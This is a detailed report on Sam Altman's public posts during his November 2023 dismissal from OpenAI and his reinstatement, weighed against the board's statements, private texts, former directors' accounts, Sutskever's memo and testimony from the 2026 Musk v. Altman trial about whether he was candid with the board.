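# Sam Altman's public posts during his November 2023 firing, compared with the board's accounts and the WilmerHale review

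## The firing and the return, 17 to 22 November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave almost no other explanation. Most of the staff then threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board.

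Altman posted on X, formerly Twitter, during those days, starting with a message that opened "i loved my time at openai". The directors who removed him spoke at length only later, in interviews and then under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, which went to trial in spring 2026. The law firm WilmerHale also reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. These records differ on whether Altman had been candid with his board.

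### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they created a for-profit arm in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they invested, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said that the nonprofit's board would control the company and that the company's primary duty was to the OpenAI Charter, which sets out the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task a person can, benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes at one time, and those directors could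 not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, a simple majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws also let a majority remove a fellow director by written consent, without a formal meeting or any warning.

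Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he said so on stage in June 2023 and described his only financial interest as an "immaterial" one through Y Combinator, the startup investor he had once run. At the 2026 trial he testified that he had been the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, according to Lopatto and Field's running notes from the courtroom for The Verge, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His choice to hold no equity kept the directors with a financial stake in the minority, but it also left him without a founder's block of voting shares with which to resist a dismissal.

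At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and the remaining directors could not agree with Altman on replacements. Three of the six who remained were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The departures reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four, which the independent directors could reach only with Sutskever. In the later disputes, "the prior board" refers to these four.

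### From the vote to the deal

The New York Times reconstructed the week from interviews with more than 25 people, in an article that the Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It reports that the four directors voted one by one to remove Altman during a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of Thursday 16 November, Pacific time. They moved fast and in secret because they feared that he would rally his network against them. A document that surfaced at the trial, dated 16 November and signed by all four directors, ended Altman's employment and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. The Verge's Hayden Field described the document in May 2026 (*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The directors told Murati on Thursday night, and Sutskever texted Altman to ask for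 a talk at noon on Friday.

Altman joined the short call on 17 November from a hotel in Las Vegas and found every director there except Brockman. According to the Times, he asked "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief. Altman's 2026 testimony is compatible with that account. He said that the directors repeated the candour charge and refused to go into the reasons, and that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos.

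Brockman posted exact times that evening, and Axios reprinted them in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). Sutskever texted him at 12:19 p.m. and sent a video link at 12:23. The directors told him they were removing him from the board but he would keep his job, and OpenAI published its announcement around the same time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, puts the firing at 3:28 p.m. Eastern (12:28 p.m. Pacific), which fits the announcement better than Altman's noon call. Microsoft had about a minute's notice. Brockman resigned within hours.

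That afternoon the directors told about 15 executives by phone that Altman had lied to the board, and that for legal reasons they could not elaborate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, protested that it could not be the board's duty to let the company die. Toner answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Under the 2019 documents this was a defensible reading of her duty, since the board owed its loyalty to the mission and the business was a means to it. The executives reacted very badly to her answer and demanded that the board resign that night.

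Just before 8 a.m. on Saturday 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley telephoned Altman to ask for help in stabilising the company. More than two dozen supporters gathered at his house, and Murati told the board that she could not stay on as interim chief executive. Altman posted "i love openai employees so much", and dozens of staff replied with hearts. The directors were willing to consider his return if new board members could keep him in check. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter whom both sides accepted, helped them negotiate.

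The talks broke down on Sunday 19 November. Altman and his allies had set a deadline for the directors to resign, 10 a.m. in the Times account and 5 p.m. in Mowshowitz's. The two sides could not agree on who would join the board, whether Altman would have a seat on it, or whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then posted that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Mowshowitz times that post at 2:53 a.m. Eastern on Monday, or 11:53 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* reverses the two events, listing Microsoft's offer under the 19th and Shear's appointment under the 20th. The appointment came first, because Nadella wrote in his post that he looked forward to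 getting to know Shear.

On Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter telling the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Published counts of the signatures vary, mostly because employees kept signing during the day. Mowshowitz recorded 505 of 770 employees early on and then about 650; Fortune (2023) reported more than 700 of roughly 750; the Times reported more than 700 of 770. Field's later figure of "more than 750" is harder to credit because Fortune put the entire staff at roughly 750. The safest figure is more than 700 of about 770, or over nine in ten.

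Sutskever also signed the letter. At 5:15 a.m. Pacific he had posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. His change of side was not enough to reverse the decision, because the three independent directors were still a majority of the four members left after Altman and Brockman were gone.

D'Angelo and Altman broke the deadlock on Tuesday 21 November, when D'Angelo proposed the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers as a director. OpenAI announced a deal in principle just after 10 p.m. Pacific time, when it was already 22 November in New York, the date many accounts give for Altman's return. Under the deal, Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would chair a new board with Summers and D'Angelo, the only member of the prior board to stay. Altman also accepted an independent investigation of his leadership and of the dismissal. Taylor and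 Summers later oversaw that investigation, the WilmerHale review, as a special committee. OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

### What the board's side told the public

The directors published very little that week to compare with Altman's posts. In its announcement of 17 November, OpenAI (2023) explained his departure in two sentences. In the first, it attributed the departure to "a deliberative review process" and accused him of a lack of candour that had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. In the second, it said the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. It gave no incident, date or subject, and most of the text concerned Murati's qualifications and OpenAI's mission. OpenAI also said Brockman would be "stepping down" as chair, whereas Brockman wrote that the directors had removed him.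 On 18 November, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had declined to say what the alleged lack of candour was about.

According to the Times, the directors said little in public partly because OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit their statements. They were little more open in private. When Nadella telephoned D'Angelo on Friday 17 November to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no but spoke only in generalities. Sutskever answered the complaint that this was a coup by calling it "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which defended the board's right to act but did not explain its reasons.

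The fullest statement of that first weekend came from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who wrote to staff on Saturday that the decision was not made in response to "malfeasance" or anything related to the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios printed the memo in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap was reporting what he had understood from several conversations with the directors, and he was hardly neutral, since his was the second signature on Monday's letter. His phrase is also milder than theirs. Both parties can be at fault for a breakdown in communication, but the directors had accused Altman alone of a lack of candour, and on Friday they had used the word "lied". D'Angelo's answer to Nadella supports the memo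 on the narrower matter of financial wrongdoing.

On Sunday, as the talks failed, the directors issued a second statement. They stood by the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Citing his behavior as well as his lack of transparency widened the complaint slightly, but the directors still gave no example. Field reports that Murati texted Nadella to say she was not putting her name on something, apparently this statement.

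At 1:01 a.m. on Monday, a few hours into the job, Shear (2023) wrote in a long post on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting. He said the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its real reasoning was "completely different from that", but he did not say what it was. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. His account conflicted with the most common explanation in the press at the time, that cautious directors had fired a chief executive who was moving too fast. But Shear was ruling out a disagreement over safety policy, and a director can agree with a chief executive on policy and still believe that he has misdescribed the company's safety procedures to the board. Allegations of that kind came out later, and they are harder to reconcile with Lightcap's broader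 denial than with Shear's. Shear also said the process had been "handled very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days.

In Monday's letter, the signatories told the directors that despite many requests for specifics, "you have never provided any written evidence". They also quoted the board as having said that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", whereas the Times account of Toner's reply has the weaker "could". The charge about evidence is probably fair as a description of what the executives received, but the independent directors did have written material. Before the firing, Sutskever had sent them the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document of screenshots and allegations about Altman. Field reports that much of its material came from Murati. Both she and Sutskever signed Monday's letter, Murati first and Sutskever twelfth.

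None of this reached the public in 2023. On 24 November, after Altman's return, OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) reported that the board had given no explanation beyond its charge that he had not been candid. The new directors were no more forthcoming at first. In December the investor Ron Conway, a friend of Altman's, texted him urging him to end the talk about why he had been fired, and Altman replied that the board "really want silence".

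## What Altman posted, and what he wrote privately on the same days

Altman published his first post within two hours of the board's announcement on Friday 17 November. "i loved my time at openai," he wrote, and called it "transformative for me personally, and hopefully the world a little bit". He said he had most of all loved working with "such talented people" and would "have more to say about what's next later", and he ended with a saluting emoji. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) printed the full text that day and remarked that the lower case was normal for his personal posts.

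Nearly all of this expresses feeling, and the past tense reads as if he had accepted that he was out. He promised to talk about "what's next", meaning his plans rather than the firing. He did not address the directors' accusation, made publicly just before, that he had lacked candour. Daring Fireball called their statement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards.

### Friday night

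It was Greg Brockman who described how the board carried out the firing. He first posted his message to staff, "based on today's news, i quit". His longer post, which gave the times of the calls, is stamped 11:42 p.m. in Know Your Meme's copy, presumably Eastern time, or 8:42 p.m. in San Francisco. Brockman wrote on behalf of both men: "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did today." He disclosed that Murati had known since the night before, and ended by promising "greater things coming soon".

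Brockman was not on the noon call in which Sutskever told Altman that he was out, so his account of it must be second-hand, most likely from Altman. Heath and Davis noted in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, The Verge's running log of the crisis, that Altman reshared the post. By resharing it, Altman endorsed a factual account of the procedure without writing one himself. Brockman complained about how sudden the dismissal was, and he did not discuss the board's reasons either.

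That night Altman posted that the day had been "sorta like reading your own eulogy while you're still alive". He called the outpouring of love awesome and advised people to tell their friends how great they are. Friends and colleagues were writing to him. One text, shown at the 2026 trial, came from Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023. She wrote that she hoped he was ok and that she had no idea what was going on. Altman's post expressed gratitude, but it also showed anyone who read it, including directors, how much support he had.

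Altman then posted a pointed joke: "if i start going off", he wrote, the OpenAI board should go after him for "the full value of my shares". A company can sometimes reclaim shares from a departing executive who breaks an agreement with it, for instance by attacking it in public. Altman had no direct shares, so their full value was zero and the board had no such hold over him. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* includes a text from October 2022 in which he told Musk, "I personally have no equity and never have."

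People who knew this could take the post as gallows humour or as a warning that he was free to talk and might do so. He probably meant both. Readers who did not know it would have thought he owned part of OpenAI. Of all his posts that week, this one came closest to threatening a reply to the board, but he never made one.

### Hearts and a guest badge

By Saturday afternoon, news coverage had shifted from Altman's departure to his possible return. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* carries a headline stamped 3:47 p.m. Pacific about investors trying to get him reinstated, and The Verge reported that the board was asking him to come back. A few hours later he posted "i love the openai team so much". The Verge and NDTV both give this wording, while The New York Times has "employees" in place of "the openai team". NDTV, which dates the post to Sunday because it was already Sunday in India,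 counted more than 4.3 million views. Brockman replied with a heart, and many OpenAI employees reposted the message with hearts.

The post itself is seven words of affection. Multiple sources told Alex Heath of The Verge that employees used the hearts to signal to the board who would leave to follow Altman to a new company. *Turmoil at OpenAI*, by Porter, Heath and Patel, reports that a source close to Altman gave the same explanation on Sunday, the day after the post. The timing suited that purpose, because Altman's side had set the directors a deadline of 5 p.m. on Saturday, which passed without a deal, and then another of 5 p.m. on Sunday. None of this establishes that Altman wrote the post to prompt the hearts.

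On Sunday 19 November he went back to OpenAI's office to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge, with the caption "first and last time i ever wear one of these". The photograph presented him as a guest in the building, and the caption was a joking ultimatum that he would come back as chief executive or not at all. He posted it while the directors were still deciding and the source close to him was telling The Verge that things would take "a different path" if the deadline passed.

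### The texts with Murati

Altman's private messages from that evening came out at the trial in 2026. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. He told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had answered that it "doesn't work" and it was time to prepare for "plan b". Later he asked her, "can you indicate directionally good or bad? satya and others anxious." She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reported that the exchange had inspired "countless memes" by the time Altman testified.

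Field puts that question at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday, which cannot be San Francisco time. Murati then told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place "tonight", and when he asked who, she described Emmett Shear as "rando twitch guy". But Nadella had welcomed Shear by name in a public post before midnight. If the exhibit's timestamps are in Universal Time, Altman asked his question at around 6:30 p.m. on Sunday, an hour and a half after the second deadline, which would put the exchange before Nadella's post.

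In these messages he is much less sure of himself than in the badge photograph. He asked to join the meeting, and Murati said the board did not want him there. "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps," he wrote, but he said he was not sure what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him. By Sunday he was treating legal action as a real possibility, after joking in public on Friday about the board coming after him.

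Altman's offer to walk away counts in his favour. He made it in private, where it could not win him public approval, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted only his job back. But in the same hours he was also trying to force the directors out. He asked Murati whether it was time to send them the employees' letter, which became public the next day. She thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". So Altman knew about the letter before the board received it and had a say in when to use it. The revolt was less spontaneous than it looked on X, though that does not make the signatures insincere.

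Murati, whom Altman trusted, also told him that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" and explained why he could not be chief executive. Field reports that he replied by challenging the board's inconsistency, asking why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He did not ask what the reasons were in the published extracts, but Field quotes only a fraction of the 78 messages, and he may have asked elsewhere or by telephone.

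Altman seems to have written to Murati as an ally throughout. He knew from Brockman's post, if not earlier, that the directors had told her about the firing a day in advance. The published messages don't suggest he knew how much of the case against him had started with her.

### To Microsoft and back

Late on Sunday, Altman quoted Nadella's announcement of the new research team at Microsoft and added "the mission continues". The directors were defending the dismissal as the only way to protect OpenAI's mission. Altman was rallying the staff by telling them that the mission would move with him, so they could leave without abandoning it.

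Altman's employment was still unsettled when he posted this. Porter and colleagues reported that on Monday Microsoft's staff directory still listed him as a guest from OpenAI. By that night Nadella did not seem to know whether Altman would join, and on Tuesday Altman was still negotiating with the board to return.

"I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever posted early on Monday morning. "I never intended to harm OpenAI." He promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman quoted the post within moments, adding only hearts. This was generous to the man who had told him he was fired. It was also useful, because it showed the other directors and the staff that they could change sides without penalty.

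Sutskever had expressed regret for taking part in the firing and for the harm, but he had not withdrawn any of his allegations about Altman. According to Porter and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal traced his reversal to an emotional conversation with Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife. Sutskever had conducted the couple's civil ceremony at OpenAI's offices in 2019. Such an appeal could make him reconsider the consequences of the firing even if he still believed the reasons for it.

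Business Insider reported the same day that Sutskever had given employees two explanations for the firing: that Altman had assigned the same project to two people, and that he had given two board members different opinions about a member of staff. The first is a complaint about management, but the second, if accurate, concerns his candour with the board. Both explanations came from a leak rather than a board statement, so Altman was under no obligation to respond, but from Monday onward he had something more specific to deny.

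In one of his two other posts on Monday, he wrote that "we are all going to work together some way or other" and finished with "one team, one mission". "Some way or other" was accurate, since he was pursuing both a move to Microsoft and a return to OpenAI. In the other post, he said that his and Nadella's "top priority" was ensuring that OpenAI "continues to thrive", and he assured partners and customers that its operations would continue. This post was more factual because it made a commitment that customers could hold him to, although OpenAI had just replaced him for the second time.

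In private messages that morning, Murati urged Nadella to publicly support the OpenAI team soon, saying it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. There is no sign that she asked Altman for the same thing, though his "one team, one mission" post would have met the request.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman was in a text thread about who should sit on OpenAI's next board with three Microsoft executives: Nadella, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court first released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out, and GeekWire described the version that restored them. The executives discussed well over a dozen people. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon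 director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott also offered to quit for six months and serve on the board himself, though the offer was "not really serious".

By evening Altman had proposed the three-person board that OpenAI announced that night, which had no seat for him. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that he was "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him" and the state of things, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this … can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

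GeekWire credits the proposal to Altman, while the New York Times reports that D'Angelo suggested Summers. Both accounts could be true if Altman was passing on terms he got from D'Angelo, and the word "accept" suggests a response to an offer.

Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had a say over a nonprofit board in which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions. Microsoft's Smith objected to Summers, who joined the board anyway. The thread is more awkward for Altman than for Microsoft, because he was asking OpenAI's biggest investor whether it could accept the people who would supervise him. Two of those people later oversaw the investigation into his dismissal, and he had already been talking to one of them.

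After OpenAI announced the deal, Altman posted his longest message of the week. He wrote "i love openai" and said that everything he had done over the past few days had been "in service of keeping this team and its mission together". He said that joining Microsoft was clearly the best path for him and the team when he decided to do it on Sunday evening, but that "with the new board and w satya's support", he was now looking forward to returning to OpenAI.

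The private record mostly supports this post's factual claims. Altman was discussing a "plan b" on Sunday evening, and Nadella did support him. But Altman left out how conditional the Microsoft decision was and how far Nadella's support had extended into choosing directors. His claim about his motives covers only the days after the firing, so it doesn't address the board's charge, which was about the time before it.

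### The late November posts and the innocent reading

In these posts from 17 to 22 November, Altman did not deny the candour charge, dispute any incident or describe what he had told the directors. He came closest to doing so on 29 November, the day OpenAI formally reinstated him. An archived copy of his feed, Altman (2023), shows a row of coloured hearts above the company's announcement, followed by two posts in a more serious tone.

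In one post he defended D'Angelo against questions about a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot service called Poe and is a large customer of OpenAI. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had "always been very clear with me and the Board" about the conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary. He added that OpenAI would handle such conflicts through "full disclosure" and leave the decisions to the board. His account of D'Angelo's conduct is the most detailed factual statement in the series. It vouches for the candour of a director who had voted to dismiss Altman for not being candid, and who was staying on the board to supervise him.

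In the other he wrote that there had been "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board". He said it was important to learn from the experience, welcomed the independent review, and thanked Toner and McCauley. The word "misunderstandings" refers to the charge but softens it, as "breakdown in communication" does in Lightcap's memo. He gave no example of what anyone had misunderstood, and one of the archived replies reads, "We still just want to know wtf happened."

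Much of the innocent explanation for Altman's silence is persuasive. The board had publicly accused him without giving details, and a bare denial would have added little. He was worried about lawsuits, and a lawyer would have told him to keep quiet about his dealings with the directors. From Saturday he was also negotiating with them, so a public argument over who had lied would have made a deal harder to reach. As for the affection in his posts, he had worked with some of his colleagues for eight years, and his private offer to step aside suggests that he cared what happened to them.

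Legal caution explains the later posts better than Friday's posts, since a lawyer would probably not have approved the joke about the shares. Altman could have loved the team and also calculated the effect of saying so on a Saturday evening, just after a deadline had passed.

In a January 2025 essay on his blog, Altman wrote that the firing had felt like "a dream gone wrong". He said the strangest part was the "fog of war", in which none of them could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. His account fits the board's refusal to explain itself to the executives on Friday, but it fits less well with Sunday, when Murati told him she had heard all the reasons. He called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and said he had learned the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". He accepted some of the blame for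 how the board had worked but still did not discuss whether he had misled it.

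## What former directors said later, and the replies

Helen Toner gave her first detailed account of the firing in an interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, released on 28 May 2024. By then OpenAI had closed the WilmerHale review and returned Altman to the board. She said that for years he had hampered the directors by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases "outright lying to the board", according to Fortune (2024).

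Toner said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, but that the incidents accumulated over years until all four directors could no longer believe him. People do lose trust in a colleague this way, but outsiders can check only the individual examples, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

### Toner's examples

Toner said nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Altman did not deny this, but replied that the launch was a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". *The Atlantic* had earlier reported that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s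 interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post reviewing each of her claims, rates this one as true but not clearly serious, because nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule the board had set.

Toner's later testimony partly supports that reading. She said under oath that she had found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed", as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Her answer is evidence that the directors were regularly left out and that they had put up with it.

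Her next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. She said Altman had not told the board he owned it, though he "constantly" presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of the episode, adds that his ownership meant OpenAI's investors would receive none of the fund's profits. OpenAI had already said in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. By April he no longer owned it.

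If OpenAI's explanation is right, Altman made no money from the fund, but he could still have failed to tell his directors that he legally owned it. OpenAI did not address that. There is weaker support for Toner's other claim, that Altman said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The forum post's search found no public statement in which he said this, only statements that he had no equity, and he had openly mentioned his interest through Y Combinator. He may have said something different to the board.

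Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes. She gave no details in the interview, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a case consistent with her claim. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

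The India test counts against Altman's candour only if he knew about it at the time. His statement about the three enhancements is the best way in Toner's account to check whether he was candid, because it was specific, he made it to the board itself, and the committee's records should show whether it was true. If it was false, he might still have been careless rather than dishonest.

The fourth allegation is that Altman tried to force Toner off the board after she published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. She said he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. The New York Times reported that he said McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported only that he "left a misleading perception" that another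 director wanted this. The directors reached their conclusion by comparing notes of their conversations, but they have not published the notes. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

Sutskever's later testimony helps Altman a little. He said he had thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, had discussed Toner's removal with Altman, and had supported it at one point. Altman therefore had at least one ally on the question, and the remaining dispute is about what he said about McCauley. If the Times is right, Altman made a false statement to directors about who should sit on the board supervising him, and it is hard to think of a clearer example of what the board accused him of.

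Toner said that two executives came to the board in October 2023, said they could not trust Altman, and showed the directors screenshots of him lying and manipulating people. According to Gizmodo, the two did not believe he could or would change. Tong (2024), in *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, called their approach to the board one catalyst for the firing.

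Toner did not name the two executives, but later testimony points to Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever was also a director and went on to vote for the dismissal. He had got most of his screenshots from Murati, so the evidence the two gave the board came largely from her.

### The exchange in *The Economist*

Two days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley had defended the dismissal in an article in *The Economist*, citing their duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. They also accused Altman of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder, and complained that OpenAI had released few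 details from the WilmerHale review.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation but did not accept the former directors' account of events at OpenAI. They cited the review's finding that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", a phrase that Business Insider quoted in *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

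Taylor and Summers did not deny any of the incidents. On ChatGPT they offered context, much as Altman had. Their point about safety does not address Toner's complaint, which was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, not that the products were dangerous. His openness with two directors who arrived after the crisis, and who had good reason to watch him closely, is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors.

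Their confidence in him still deserves some weight, because they had seen evidence that the public had not. But they had also endorsed his leadership in March, so finding fault with him in May would have embarrassed them.

### Sutskever's memo and deposition

Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. He said he had taken his concerns to the independent directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote the Sutskever memo in response. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed that he had held this view and had thought the right response was "termination".

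He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman had known about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he said it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial that he had gathered evidence for about a year, whereas in the deposition he described a year of thinking about it and a document he wrote on request. By both accounts, he wanted Altman gone before he wrote the memo, so it is best read as an argument for removing him.

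OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where the allegations had come from. One was that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that it fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Murati was also the source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman. Sutskever did not check that with Brockman and said "it didn't occur to me" to do so.

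He gave the same answer when Eddy asked why he had not spoken to other colleagues named in the memo. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of these colleagues, but he did not remember discussing this with the directors. He agreed that the process had been "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

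He did know some of it first-hand. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying, his lawyer objected and he did not answer. The question was fair, since a manager who tells two people what each wants to hear may be deceiving them or merely avoiding an argument. Another complaint was about indecision. According to the memo, Altman had neither accepted nor rejected conditions set by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

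Sutskever had financial reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He told the trial that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He still repeated under oath his accusation that Altman had lied, which gives it some weight. But he also runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, and presumably wants people to think the dismissal he voted for was justified.

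### The GPT-4 Turbo safety review

One claim in the memo reached the independent directors secondhand. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release.

All the screenshots in this section came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He still thought second-hand information was useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

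In a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. To be safe, she put the model through the safety review anyway.

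Peters does not name the model, but the details match the memo. Murati's testimony makes the allegation much stronger than it was when Sutskever made it, because she heard both men herself. It does not quite settle whether Altman lied. He might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have given the two of them different impressions. Murati herself called the discrepancy "misalignment". Kwon could say what he told Altman, but he still worked for Altman as OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

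Her account also casts doubt on a stronger version of the claim that Musk's lawyers put to the jury. Steven Molo, Musk's lead counsel, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was paid $1,500 an hour, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. If Murati was talking about the same model, the first assumption was wrong, because she made sure that the review took place.

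### Testimony at the trial

Murati had complained about Altman long before the firing. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to him directly, she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was producing chaos. She objected that he criticised her area to other people instead of to her. She also wrote that he would tell her a team was failing while saying that one of them didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. Field's account of the document can be read as saying that Murati was the one who lacked the information, but the quoted passage is ambiguous.

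When counsel asked Murati whether, by the fall of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her, she paused for a long time and answered "not always", though she described her criticism as "completely management related". She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. But she criticised the directors' decision too, and said that it had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

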